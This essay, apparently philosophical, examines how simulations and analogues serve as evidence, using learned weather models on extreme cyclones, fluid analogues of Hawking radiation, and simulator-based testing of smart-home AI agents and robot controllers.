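| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on data that included strong cyclones reached Category 5, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3, and nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. When the researchers started those models from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the models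 again predicted that it would weaken.

On the usual tests, these models predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones about as well as the models trained on all the data. A forecaster who had checked only average accuracy would have had no reason to expect the failure.

The models' training data included plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so a lack of low pressures in the data doesn't fully explain the problem. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, as the waves in Hide's ring do, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way, but the models trained without strong Pacific cyclones still matched the fully trained ones on only 3 of 13 Pacific storms.

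Sun and colleagues also checked whether the predicted winds and pressures fitted together. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, they approximately satisfy

g·dZ/dr = V²/r + f·V

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, the surface must rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outward. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this rule, even those from the models trained on all the data. These models had learned to predict a storm's strengthening fairly well without learning one of the basic balances of forces in it.

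The experiment covered one learned model and one type of storm. The researchers expected other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but later evidence is more favourable. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that in every region they examined, learned ensembles predicted record-breaking heat better than ECMWF's ensemble. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most of the weather variables it covered, and also noted that the equations of motion do not change when the weather breaks a historical record.

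Wessel and colleagues blame many of the earlier, less favourable results on unfair comparisons between single forecasts. Suppose a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 40 or 80 metres per second. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 60, which looks like a failure if the winds reach 80, whereas an ensemble can include both possibilities.

A local record can be unremarkable elsewhere, which explains the difference better than scoring does. Sun and colleagues scored all their models in the same way, so better scoring doesn't explain why removing the strong cyclones made the forecasts so much worse. The Dubai area had a local record of this kind in April 2024, when a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the highest amount there in the training data. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days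 ahead, and ECMWF's numerical model also forecast the event well. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the training data contained many similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more. They found evidence that the learned models had learned from those storms, but no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

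The limits of a learned model therefore depend on which processes its training data cover, how strong they were, and where the events happened. The model can outperform a physics-based program within those limits, but beyond them it is like Cahill and Connor's formula for wing measurements, which worked for two similar wings and failed on a third. There is more reason to trust a numerical model's forecast of an unprecedented storm, because the laws of motion still apply, although the model's rules for clouds might not.

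### Parker's conclusion and Roush's reply

Parker concludes that an object must resemble its target in the respects relevant to the question, whether materially or formally. A prediction is justified when there is good reason to believe this resemblance holds. Weather forecasting supports her view. The fluid in the tank moves like the atmosphere but does not reproduce today's weather, while a numerical model can start from today's measurements even though it contains no air. Learned models also fit her view, since they predict cyclone tracks best despite containing neither air nor the equations of motion.

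Roush calls the comparison "not probative" for two reasons. First, it sets a simulation against only the experiments that people can do. A good simulation may beat a poor experiment without beating the comparable experiment that nobody can perform. Second, "experiment is superior to simulation" can mean several things, few of them worth defending. In her own claim, she compares the two methods on the same question, with everything else equal. Parker doubts that such a comparison can be fair, because one can't intervene on a fluid and on a computer in the same way. Roush answers that only the investigators' knowledge and skill have to be equal.

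This reply defends Roush's principle but not Morgan's. Roush requires the sample to share whatever determines the answer. The tank does not meet this requirement, so she can accept that it forecasts badly. Anyone who thinks shared material is enough cannot reply this way. Parker's example is therefore a good objection to the view she was attacking, which Roush also rejects.

The ideal experiment would be of little use for a forecast, though, because it would require a second Earth with the same weather as ours today, and its storms would take just as long to develop. This delay doesn't refute Roush, whose claim is about the quality of the evidence. But a forecaster needs an answer before the storm arrives, and a computer can calculate five days of weather in much less than five days.

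## Black holes imitated in fluids

Nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a real black hole, so physicists who imitate black holes in the laboratory cannot check their predictions about it the way forecasters check theirs against the weather a few days later.

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should emit faint thermal radiation, as a warm object does, and that a heavier hole should be colder. *Observing Hawking radiation in Bose-Einstein condensates via correlation measurements* (2012) puts the temperature at no more than about 10⁻⁷ kelvin for black holes that form from collapsing stars. Radiation left over from the early universe, at about 3 kelvin, hides the Hawking radiation completely.

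Physicists therefore study fluids whose flow can trap sound the way a black hole's gravity traps light. Although the apparatus is physical, its similarity to a black hole is abstract.

### Sound in a fast-flowing fluid

According to Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, the physicist William Unruh used to illustrate black holes with a fish screaming in a waterfall. Where the water falls faster than sound travels, the scream can't get back up. Unruh (1981), in *Experimental Black-Hole Evaporation?*, showed that the resemblance is mathematically exact.

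Let v be the speed of the fluid and c the speed of sound. Sound moves at c relative to the fluid, in either direction, so a pulse of sound obeys

(dx − v·dt)² = c²·dt²

A pulse heading upstream makes progress only where v is less than c. The place where the two are equal is the *sonic horizon*. For light near a black hole of mass M, with a suitable choice of coordinates, the rule is

(dr + √(2GM/r)·dt)² = c²·dt²

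where r is the distance from the centre, G is the gravitational constant and c is now the speed of light. This is the first equation with an inward flow of speed √(2GM/r), which reaches the speed of light at the black hole's horizon.

To go beyond single pulses, Unruh took the equations for a fluid without friction or vortices and split the motion into a steady flow plus a small disturbance. He kept only the terms proportional to the disturbance and got a wave equation for sound. It has the same form as the equation for a simple field with massless particles in the curved spacetime around a black hole.

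Just outside the horizon, sound heading upstream escapes very slowly. At a distance x from the horizon its speed is about a·x, where a is the rate at which the gap between c and v widens with distance. Its distance therefore grows as eᵃᵗ, and the spacing between wave crests grows in the same way. According to quantum theory, a fluid has small fluctuations even in its quietest possible state. Unruh assumed that someone drifting with the fluid would find only these. The stretching turns them into pairs of sound waves. One wave of each pair escapes and its partner falls inward, and the escaping sound has a thermal spectrum with temperature

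T = ħa/(2πk)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a black hole, a is c³/(4GM), which gives Hawking's own formula, T = ħc³/(8πGMk).

The temperature depends only on *a*, the slope at the horizon, so the flow doesn't have to match the black hole everywhere. A fluid of constant density that converges from all sides speeds up as 1/r², while the "flow" around a black hole speeds up as 1/√r. For sound at 300 metres per second and a horizon 1 millimetre in radius, Unruh predicted a temperature of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ kelvin, and he thought the chance of measuring it extremely slim.

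He was more interested in a weakness in Hawking's calculation, which physicists call the trans-Planckian problem. If we follow the escaping waves back in time, their wavelengths shrink exponentially. Near a black hole of the Sun's mass, they shrink from tens of kilometres to below the *Planck length*, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, in about two thousandths of a second. Physicists expect the idea of smooth spacetime to fail at that scale, and nobody knows what replaces it. The fluid equations also fail, at the size of an atom, but physicists know what replaces them.

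### Pairs of sound waves in an ultracold gas

Early experiments used surface waves in water tanks. An obstacle on the bottom made the water shallower, which sped up the current and slowed the waves until they could no longer advance. The experimenters sent waves in and measured what came out, so they tested only the response to incoming waves, not radiation that arises by itself. Leonhardt (2016), in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation*, adds that a repetition of one such experiment found the same kind of scattering with and without a horizon.

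In *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015), Jeff Steinhauer, a physicist at the Technion in Israel, announced the first observation of spontaneous radiation. He used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that most of its atoms share one quantum state. In *Experimental black hole evaporation* (2016), Unruh was impressed, but Leonhardt had "severe doubts". Steinhauer had reported correlated pairs at wavelengths where his other data showed no radiation, and he hadn't measured the slope at the horizon, so he couldn't compare the temperature with the prediction. He had also analysed only the part of the data that fitted the expected pattern, which made it hard to tell signal from background.

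Steinhauer's group then improved the apparatus. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a thin thread of 8,000 rubidium atoms in a laser beam. A second laser creates a step in energy, which the experimenters sweep along the gas. Relative to the step, the gas flows like water over a waterfall.

| Millimetres per second | Outside the horizon | Inside the horizon |
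|---|---|---|
| Speed of the gas | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Speed of sound | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Sound heading upstream | escapes at 0.29 | falls back at 0.59 |

The group recorded the density along the gas in each of 7,400 runs. For every pair of points, they multiplied the two departures from the average density and averaged the product over all runs. Unrelated fluctuations cancel out in this average, while paired waves stay correlated because they leave the horizon together. When one wave is 10 micrometres outside the horizon, its partner should be about 20 micrometres inside. The group found a band of correlations within 5.5 degrees of the line this predicts. Few disturbances can link the two sides of the horizon in this way, though many can add stray sound on one side. Nobody could make this measurement on a real black hole, since it requires seeing inside.

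The group calculated a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a kelvin from the density profile. They compared the strength of the correlations at each wavelength with a thermal spectrum at that temperature, and the two agreed very well without any adjustment.

Isoard and Pavloff (2019), in *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate*, checked this result against their own theory. Their computed correlations matched the measured ones well, and their computed temperature, about 0.30 billionths of a kelvin, was close to the measured one. But they disputed that the spectrum was thermal at every wavelength. Short waves in this gas travel at different speeds from long ones, and the group's analysis had used the long-wave speeds throughout. When Isoard and Pavloff applied the same simplification to their own computed data, the result looked thermal even though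 the data were not fully thermal. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the pairs and the approximate temperature, but weak evidence for an exactly thermal spectrum.

Other groups have since used very different materials. *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026) lists a chain of ten superconducting quantum bits and several experiments in which light pulses in optical fibre create the horizon. In one of these, one photon stimulated the radiation and one came out. *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue* (2026) concerns how the radiation affects the system that produces it, an effect Hawking's calculation left out.

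Physicists disagree about what such results show about real black holes. Balbinot and Fabbri (2025), in *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes*, write that the field has verified Hawking's prediction, "although in an indirect way". The physicist Daniel Harlow, quoted in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), thinks the experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

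### The argument from independence of small-scale detail

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that experiments on a fluid could support Hawking's prediction, but that equations of the same form are not enough. The fluid model ignores atoms, and the black hole model ignores whatever spacetime is like below the Planck length. An experimenter can check that ignoring atoms does no harm, but that check doesn't show whether the other omission is harmless. Dardashti and colleagues therefore require a further reason, from outside both models and backed by evidence, to connect them.

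They illustrate this with gravity and the electric force, which both weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose we could measure only the electric force. The matching formulas alone would give us little reason to draw conclusions about gravity. But particle physics explains that the formulas match because space has three dimensions and the particles that carry each force have no mass. The weak nuclear force has heavy carriers and follows a different law. This would give us some reason to extend a result from electricity to gravity, but not to the weak force.

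The reason for connecting these systems to black holes would be that Hawking radiation doesn't depend on small-scale physics. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that it hardly depends on such physics under certain assumptions, including that the waves emerge from the unknown short-wave regime in their lowest-energy state, as judged by someone falling freely, and that the short-wave processes are much faster than any change around them. This is a theoretical result, and Dardashti and colleagues want experiments to back it up. If radiation appears in cold gases, liquid helium and glass, whose small-scale physics differs, that would be evidence that these details don't matter. They said this evidence did not yet exist, but could eventually give "a high degree of warrant" to claims about black holes.

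### The charge of circularity

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument begs the question. It starts from the premise that Hawking's model describes black holes well enough, which already implies that black holes radiate. They distinguish the claim that anything the model describes will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Experiments on any number of fluids can support only the first, but physicists want to know whether the second is true.

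Crowther and colleagues also doubt that Unruh and Schützhold's assumptions hold. One assumption is that nature singles out a particular state of motion at the smallest scales, contrary to relativity. Evidence from ordinary experiments makes this unlikely. They admit that some other argument for independence might avoid the problem.

Dardashti and colleagues, with Stephan Hartmann, had meanwhile recast the argument in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*. As a simplified example, suppose a physicist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that small-scale detail is irrelevant in every system with a horizon. The physicist is 90 percent confident that black holes radiate if the detail is irrelevant and 50 percent confident if it is not, so overall confidence is 70 percent. An experiment then detects radiation in a gas, a result three times as likely if the detail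 is irrelevant as if it is not. The probability of irrelevance rises from 50 to 75 percent, and confidence in black hole radiation rises to 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 percent. Further such experiments can raise it towards 90 percent but not above it.

A second physicist thinks that gases have no bearing on black holes and so says 70 percent whatever any laboratory experiment shows. Crowther and colleagues object that the calculation starts by assuming the first physicist's view. They compare the second physicist to someone who denies that consciousness depends on how a system is organised. Observing thousands of conscious humans wouldn't persuade that person that a country organised like a brain was conscious.

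This objection succeeds against Thébault's hope, in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), that such support could become conclusive, but it doesn't show that the first physicist is unreasonable. Someone who already thinks Hawking's model has a fair chance of being right, and who worries mainly about its behavior at short wavelengths, should be somewhat reassured that a breakdown there didn't spoil the prediction in a gas.

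### Answers since

Nappo and Cangiotti think that the circularity objection would also rule out good inferences. Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains because the shadows on it looked like those of mountains on Earth. He had to make the untested assumption that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, yet his observations surely supported his conclusion. This is a fair reply to a ban on untested assumptions. But Galileo relied on a concrete similarity between light and rock on the Moon and on Earth, and he had much better reason for his assumption than anyone has for an assumption about spacetime below the Planck length.

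In *Analogue gravity and its scientific confirmatory role*, Shahbazi (2023) uses structuralism to argue that an analogue can confirm a prediction if it can simulate the original phenomenon. Structuralism is roughly the view that science describes the structure of things rather than their nature. This argument does not resolve the dispute, because Crowther and colleagues doubt that anyone can know whether the gas simulates a real black hole.

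Nappo and Cangiotti propose a more modest argument. They start from similarities that physicists accept whether or not they trust Hawking's calculation. Both systems have a stable horizon and carry waves with a top speed, and in both the waves may depend on physics at very small scales. No known difference rules out the comparison. If radiation in the fluid survives the failure of the fluid equations at the atomic scale, it becomes a little more credible that Hawking's radiation survives too. They call the analogy material, in Hesse's broad sense, but the similarity is abstract because the black hole's horizon is produced by gravity and the fluid's by a current.

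The two accounts lead to different advice about which medium to use. On the probabilistic account of Dardashti and colleagues, an experiment provides stronger evidence in a medium whose physics is poorly known, because the result is less predictable. Nappo and Cangiotti recommend familiar media, since experimenters have to understand the apparatus to tell Hawking-like radiation from other noise. They also expect repeated successes in new materials to add less and less support, unless a new system resembles a black hole in some further relevant way. Nappo and Cangiotti's advice seems better, because much of the dispute over Steinhauer's gas was about the gas itself.

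Crowther and colleagues argue that in physics, two things are of the same kind for a given purpose if the same equations describe them, whatever they are made of. A pendulum and an electrical circuit are therefore of one kind when the question is about resonance. But the open question about black holes is whether unknown small-scale physics interferes with the radiation, and at that scale a gas of atoms can't stand in for spacetime. An experiment on the gas includes short-wave physics without requiring us to describe it, but that physics is the gas's, not spacetime's. The experiment therefore can't settle the question, just as overloading a capacitor doesn't reveal when a steel spring will yield.

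Experiments on the gas alone can show that the radiation follows from the wave equation in at least one real system, and that the radiation can survive the equation's breakdown at short wavelengths. To draw conclusions about black holes, physicists also need evidence that the equation holds near a black hole's horizon and that the short waves there emerge in the required state. The mapping between the two sets of equations can't provide this evidence, because it only compares descriptions of the two systems.

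Direct evidence might come from very small black holes, which would be hotter. Physicists have used the Fermi space telescope to look for the remains of any that formed in the early universe, but have found none. If they did detect radiation from such a black hole, Crowther and colleagues say, the fluids could serve as ordinary experiments on black holes. The fluids would be especially useful for studying the partner waves, which no telescope could detect.

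## Robots and household agents tested in simulators

An engineer who tests a robot in simulation can check the results by running the same robot in a real room, whereas physicists can't compare a fluid's radiation with that of a real black hole. The *controller*, the program that chooses the robot's movements, is usually the one the engineer will deploy, so this part of the test is as concretely similar to its target as possible. The computer imitates only the surroundings, and their similarity to real surroundings is abstract. The simulator has to approximate how an object slips in a gripper or how long a lamp takes to go dark, much as programs for airflow approximate turbulence.

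### Lamps that were still on

In a smart home, an AI agent can turn off the lights and a heater when a camera shows the car leaving. Developers usually test such agents in simulated homes. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a pass in simulation holds in a real home. The researchers issued the same commands in SimuHome, a public simulator, and in a home with real lamps and sensors, and applied the same test to both. A camera provided the physical evidence, and before each session the brightness it recorded with the lamp on and off had to differ by at least 20 times the usual fluctuation. Dusk and midday sun spoiled several sessions. The researchers discarded these rather than count them as agreement.

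They defined two measures. If S is the verdict in the simulator and R the verdict in the real home, then

verdict fidelity = P(S = R)

false clearance risk = P(R = fail, given that S = pass)

A *false clearance* occurs when something passes in simulation but fails in the real setting. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know what share of simulator passes are false clearances. That share can be high even when the simulator and the real setting agree on most tasks. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks pass in the simulator and 5 of those fail in the home, while the other 90 fail in both. The verdicts agree on 95 tasks, but half of the passes are false clearances.

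The main trials were 240 commands to turn a lamp on or off, each followed by a check after a fixed delay. All 240 passed in the simulator. In the home, whether a command passed depended on what the researchers checked and when.

| What they checked in the home | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| State read as the command finished | 240 |
| State that the software reported after the delay | 20 |
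| Light in the room after the delay, by camera | 42 |
| State of the lamp once it had settled | 0 |

All 42 failures the camera caught followed commands to turn a lamp off, and all occurred with delays of a quarter of a second or less. In an earlier pilot, the camera showed the lamp still lit in all five trials with a delay of a tenth of a second, although the software usually reported it as off, and the lamp went dark a moment later. The false clearance risk for the same commands was therefore 100, 8, 17.5 or 0 percent, depending on the definition of success. Results within the simulator also depend on timing. Zhan and colleagues cite SimuHome's developers, who found that checking three seconds later raised one agent's success rate at changing the lights from 44 to 62 percent.

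A lamp that stays lit for a fraction of a second is harmless. The researchers chose lamps as a safe substitute for devices such as a heater on a smart plug, but they didn't test whether heaters fail in the same way. The zero in the last row is more reassuring, but even 240 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 percent. Repeated trials on two lamps also aren't independent.

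By using real lamps, the researchers included a delay that the simulator had left out, without having to model it. Delays can also occur in software. When someone switched on a television in the home by hand, the software kept reporting it as off, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. At two other sites, none of the 200 trials produced a false clearance in the software's reports or in the settled state. The lamp switches there changed their reported state only after the device had confirmed the command. The cameras at those sites couldn't time events shorter than a second, so the researchers drew no conclusion about brief failures.

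### Forecasting failures on an unmeasured path

Zhan and colleagues next tried to predict false clearances. They sorted the simulated passes in their first trials by what they had checked, whether the command was on or off, and which chain of devices carried it out. For a group with n passes, of which k failed in the home, they estimated the risk as

(k + ½)/(n + 1)

For 3 failures in 9 passes, this gives 35 percent. For no failures in 9, it gives 5 percent rather than zero, because a short run of successes doesn't prove that failure is impossible.

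They fixed these estimates in advance and applied them to a chain they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes came from the real home's software connected to virtual devices instead of from SimuHome. This intermediate set-up was concretely similar to the home in its software but only abstractly similar in its lamps and sensors, so the trials tested the effect of adding the physical devices.

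The researchers scored each forecast by its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success). Lower scores are better. In the larger of two rounds, the camera showed 31 failures in 96 trials. A forecaster who trusted every simulated pass, and so gave each a 1 percent risk of failure, would score (31 × 0.99² + 65 × 0.01²)/96 = 0.317.

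| Basis of the forecast | First round, 36 trials | Second round, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the simulated pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Chain of devices and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Check, direction and chain of devices | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The researchers' forecast, in the last row, beat the one based only on the chain and the delay in all eleven sessions. But in seven of the eight sessions of the second round, a simple record of each device's past delays did better still. Curtains had kept the lighting steady in that round, and the researchers suggest that such records work best when conditions stay the same. Six of those eight sessions gave identical results in all twelve trials, so the eight sessions provide much less evidence than eight independent tests would. The failures were regular enough to forecast, at least in this one home.

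### A second simulator and a live agent

Zhan and colleagues tried requiring a pass in two simulators by running 160 of the light trials in a second one, S5-HES. It advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not produce a result for the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. In the other 120, its results always matched SimuHome's, including in 21 trials where the camera had recorded failures.

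Requiring a pass in both simulators reduced the risk of false clearance from 30 in 160, or 18.75 percent, to 21 in 120, or 17.5 percent. The whole reduction came from discarding the 40 trials that the second simulator couldn't handle. Agreement between two simulators is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and these two omitted the same delay.

Most of these trials used a fixed list of commands. The pattern was similar when an agent that plans its actions in advance chose the commands. In 32 trials, the camera caught 12 brief failures, none of which remained once the lamp had settled. A simpler agent, which decided on each step as it went, took the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials, and results could not be compared without matching actions. In simulation, the same agent program took the intended action every time after the researchers changed both the language model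 and the service that ran it. The controller that an engineer has to hold constant between test and deployment therefore includes the model and the way it is served, as well as the agent's code.

### What a simulated trial is worth

A robot arm can miss an object, drop it or let go in the wrong place, and the outcome varies with the object's shape and position. Engineers therefore want the average success rate over many set-ups, but real trials are slow, so researchers often run only 20 to 40.

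Simulation can make those few trials more informative if the engineer repeats each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same place. Let F be the real score of a trial and G its simulated score. The engineer also simulates many further set-ups to find θ, the average simulated score overall. If the paired set-ups score higher in simulation than θ, they were probably easier than usual, and the real average is probably too high as well. A better estimate is

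average of F − β·(average of G on the pairs − θ)

where β is a weight. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60 percent of the real trials. The simulated rate is 50 percent for the same set-ups but 40 percent over all set-ups. With a weight of 0.9, the estimate falls from 60 to 51 percent.

If simulated runs are unlimited, the engineer knows θ exactly, and the variance per real trial is

Var(F) − 2β·Cov(F, G) + β²·Var(G)

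This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G), where it equals (1 − ρ²)·Var(F) and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across trials. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.19 of its original value, so each real trial is worth about 5.3 trials without simulation (1/0.19). With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.91, and each real trial is worth about 1.1.

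With n real trials and k further simulated ones, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that the factor is

1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)

With 100 real trials, 900 additional simulated trials and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.271, so each real trial is worth 3.7 real trials used alone. Even with a perfect correlation, it would be worth at most (k + n)/n, or 10.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied a related method, SureSim, to a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a single image. They tested whether a controller trained only to put a tomato on a plate could move other objects. They also tested a general-purpose controller, π0, which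 had been trained to put seven objects into a box.

The last column of the table gives the value of each real trial with the best weight and unlimited simulated runs.

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Value of a real trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's distance from the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 100 |
| Arm trained on a tomato | 60 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Arm with π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
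| Arm with π0, the three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot's error in following commanded speeds | 200 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

The car's simulator could reconstruct a scene from the recording of a real drive. A simulated run could therefore begin with the actual road and traffic, just as a weather forecast starts from today's measurements, which helps explain the very high correlation. With only 781 further simulated runs, each real trial was worth about 5.8 trials instead of 100. For the four-legged robot, 400 further runs reduced the variance by 0.3 percent.

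The two rows for π0 show that a simulator can get the average nearly right and still be useless for this purpose. In the three easier positions, the arm scored 98 percent in reality and 93 percent in simulation, but the few real failures didn't happen with the objects that caused trouble in simulation. Including the fourth position, which was harder in both settings, raised the correlation to 0.59. By contrast, a simulator whose scores were always 30 points too low would correlate perfectly with reality, and the paired trials would remove the error.

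In practice, SureSim saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials in the two cases with a useful correlation, so each remaining real trial was worth about 1.3 trials without simulation. This is less than the table allows, probably in part because Badithela and colleagues required a margin of error that is valid for small samples, and their corrected scores can range much more widely than the original scores.

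SureSim also fixes the weight at 1. If real and simulated scores vary equally, that weight helps only when their correlation is above one half, and in the case with almost no correlation it doubled the variance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) reports a separate test in which SureSim, given 30 real samples and 20 additional simulated ones, was less accurate than a plain average of the real results. That test had few simulated runs and little tuning, so it is weak evidence against the method, but it is a reason for caution when using it on a small scale.

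All these calculations concern an average. Luo and colleagues point out that an average may not capture what matters most for safety, which is whether the system is reliable in every kind of situation. A robot that succeeds in 98 percent of trials may do something dangerous in the other 2 percent, and measuring its success rate more precisely would not reveal that.

### Simulators learned from video

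Someone has to give a physics-based simulator the shape, weight and friction of every object. A learned video simulator instead takes the current images from the robot's cameras and the movements the controller has chosen, and predicts the next images. The controller responds to those, and the cycle repeats. Like a learned weather model, the video simulator gets its rules from records of what happened before.

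*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes such a simulator, which a team at Google DeepMind built by training the company's video generator, Veo, on recordings of robots. The team tested eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

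The team then tested the best version with four changes to the scene: a coloured cloth on the table, a small unfamiliar toy nearby, a large one, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. In both simulation and reality, the toys hurt performance least and the unfamiliar object to pick up hurt it most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four pairs of rates, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

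The generated videos sometimes contained errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper touched something else. Each video lasted only eight seconds, and people had to watch them to judge success.

Later systems are faster and use another AI model to judge the trials. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight controllers through 4,186 simulated trials of 30 seconds each and compared the scores with a public leaderboard of real trials. The correlation was 0.989, having risen as they added trials. They gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 5 so that a controller wouldn't lose all credit when a simulator error made an object vanish from the video.

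*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, each tested in 90 matched sessions. But this was an easier test, because the simulator received each controller's whole sequence of actions and had to predict only their effects, not how the controller would react to an error in the generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.877, from 20 real and 50 simulated trials per controller. It also finds that the types of failure in simulation broadly match the real ones. This adds useful evidence because a simulator could get the success rate right while the simulated robot failed for the wrong reasons.

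Twenty trials give a rough estimate of the real success rate. A controller that succeeds half the time will typically score anywhere from 39 to 61 percent. Conditions in the laboratory can also change. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 real trials, and then in none of 8 from the same starting positions after someone had reorganised the laboratory.

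Jeon and colleagues also edited the scenes to look like a spacecraft, a mine or a disaster site, and the simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The controllers kept nearly the same order when the pictures changed, but nobody ran them in a real mine, where dust or poor light might change the order. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the simulator could be used to test robots before sending them to such places.

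### Ranking controllers and predicting a success rate

The correlations for video simulators are calculated across the average scores of different controllers, while those in the table are calculated across individual trials of a single system. The formula for the value of a real trial requires a correlation across trials, so Jeon and colleagues' 0.989 doesn't mean that each real trial, combined with simulation, is as informative as 46 real trials alone.

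A correlation between simulated and real success rates across controllers also doesn't show that the simulated rates are accurate. Suppose three controllers succeed in 90, 60 and 30 percent of real trials and in 45, 30 and 15 percent of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, but every simulated rate is half the real one. An engineer could use the simulation to choose the best of the three, but one who needs a controller that succeeds at least 80 percent of the time would wrongly reject the first.

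Researchers often measure the quality of a simulation's ranking by the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each controller, they find the others that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. They then average these differences over all the controllers. If the real rates are 80, 75 and 40 percent and the simulated ones are 50, 60 and 20, the simulation reverses the first two controllers, so each has a violation of 5 points. The third has none, so the average is 3.3 points. Reversing two nearly equal controllers adds little to the average, which makes sense if the aim is to choose a good one.

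Predicted rates can be too low or too high. The Veo simulator's rates were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly above the real ones. The paper argues that its simulator is still useful for selecting candidates, which is reasonable when one controller does much better than another. Scores that are too high are more dangerous when deciding whether to deploy a controller, because they lead people to approve controllers that they should reject.

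Fitting a line through the results of earlier controllers could correct the rates, but a new controller might not fall on that line. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

Results can also depend on how researchers use a simulator. *PolaRiS* (2025), which builds simulated scenes from real ones, reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results, based on 50 simulated and 20 real trials per controller and task. But its researchers first trained every controller for another 1,000 steps to prepare it for simulation, so the simulated controllers were not exactly the originals. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared PolaRiS with their own simulator on seven tasks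 without this extra training. Their simulator's results had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results, and the average for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower.

More careful modelling of the surroundings can help too. Li and colleagues describe a study of one two-armed robot in which the average error fell from 17.5 percentage points with a standard method to 7 with a carefully built simulation. The correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.90, but with only ten combinations of task and controller, that increase could be due to chance.

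A simulator that predicts rates inaccurately can still be good at finding dangerous behaviour. The Google DeepMind team generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe actions. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same way. A false alarm in such a search uses up one real test. But we can't estimate from two confirmed cases how many dangerous actions the simulator would miss, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

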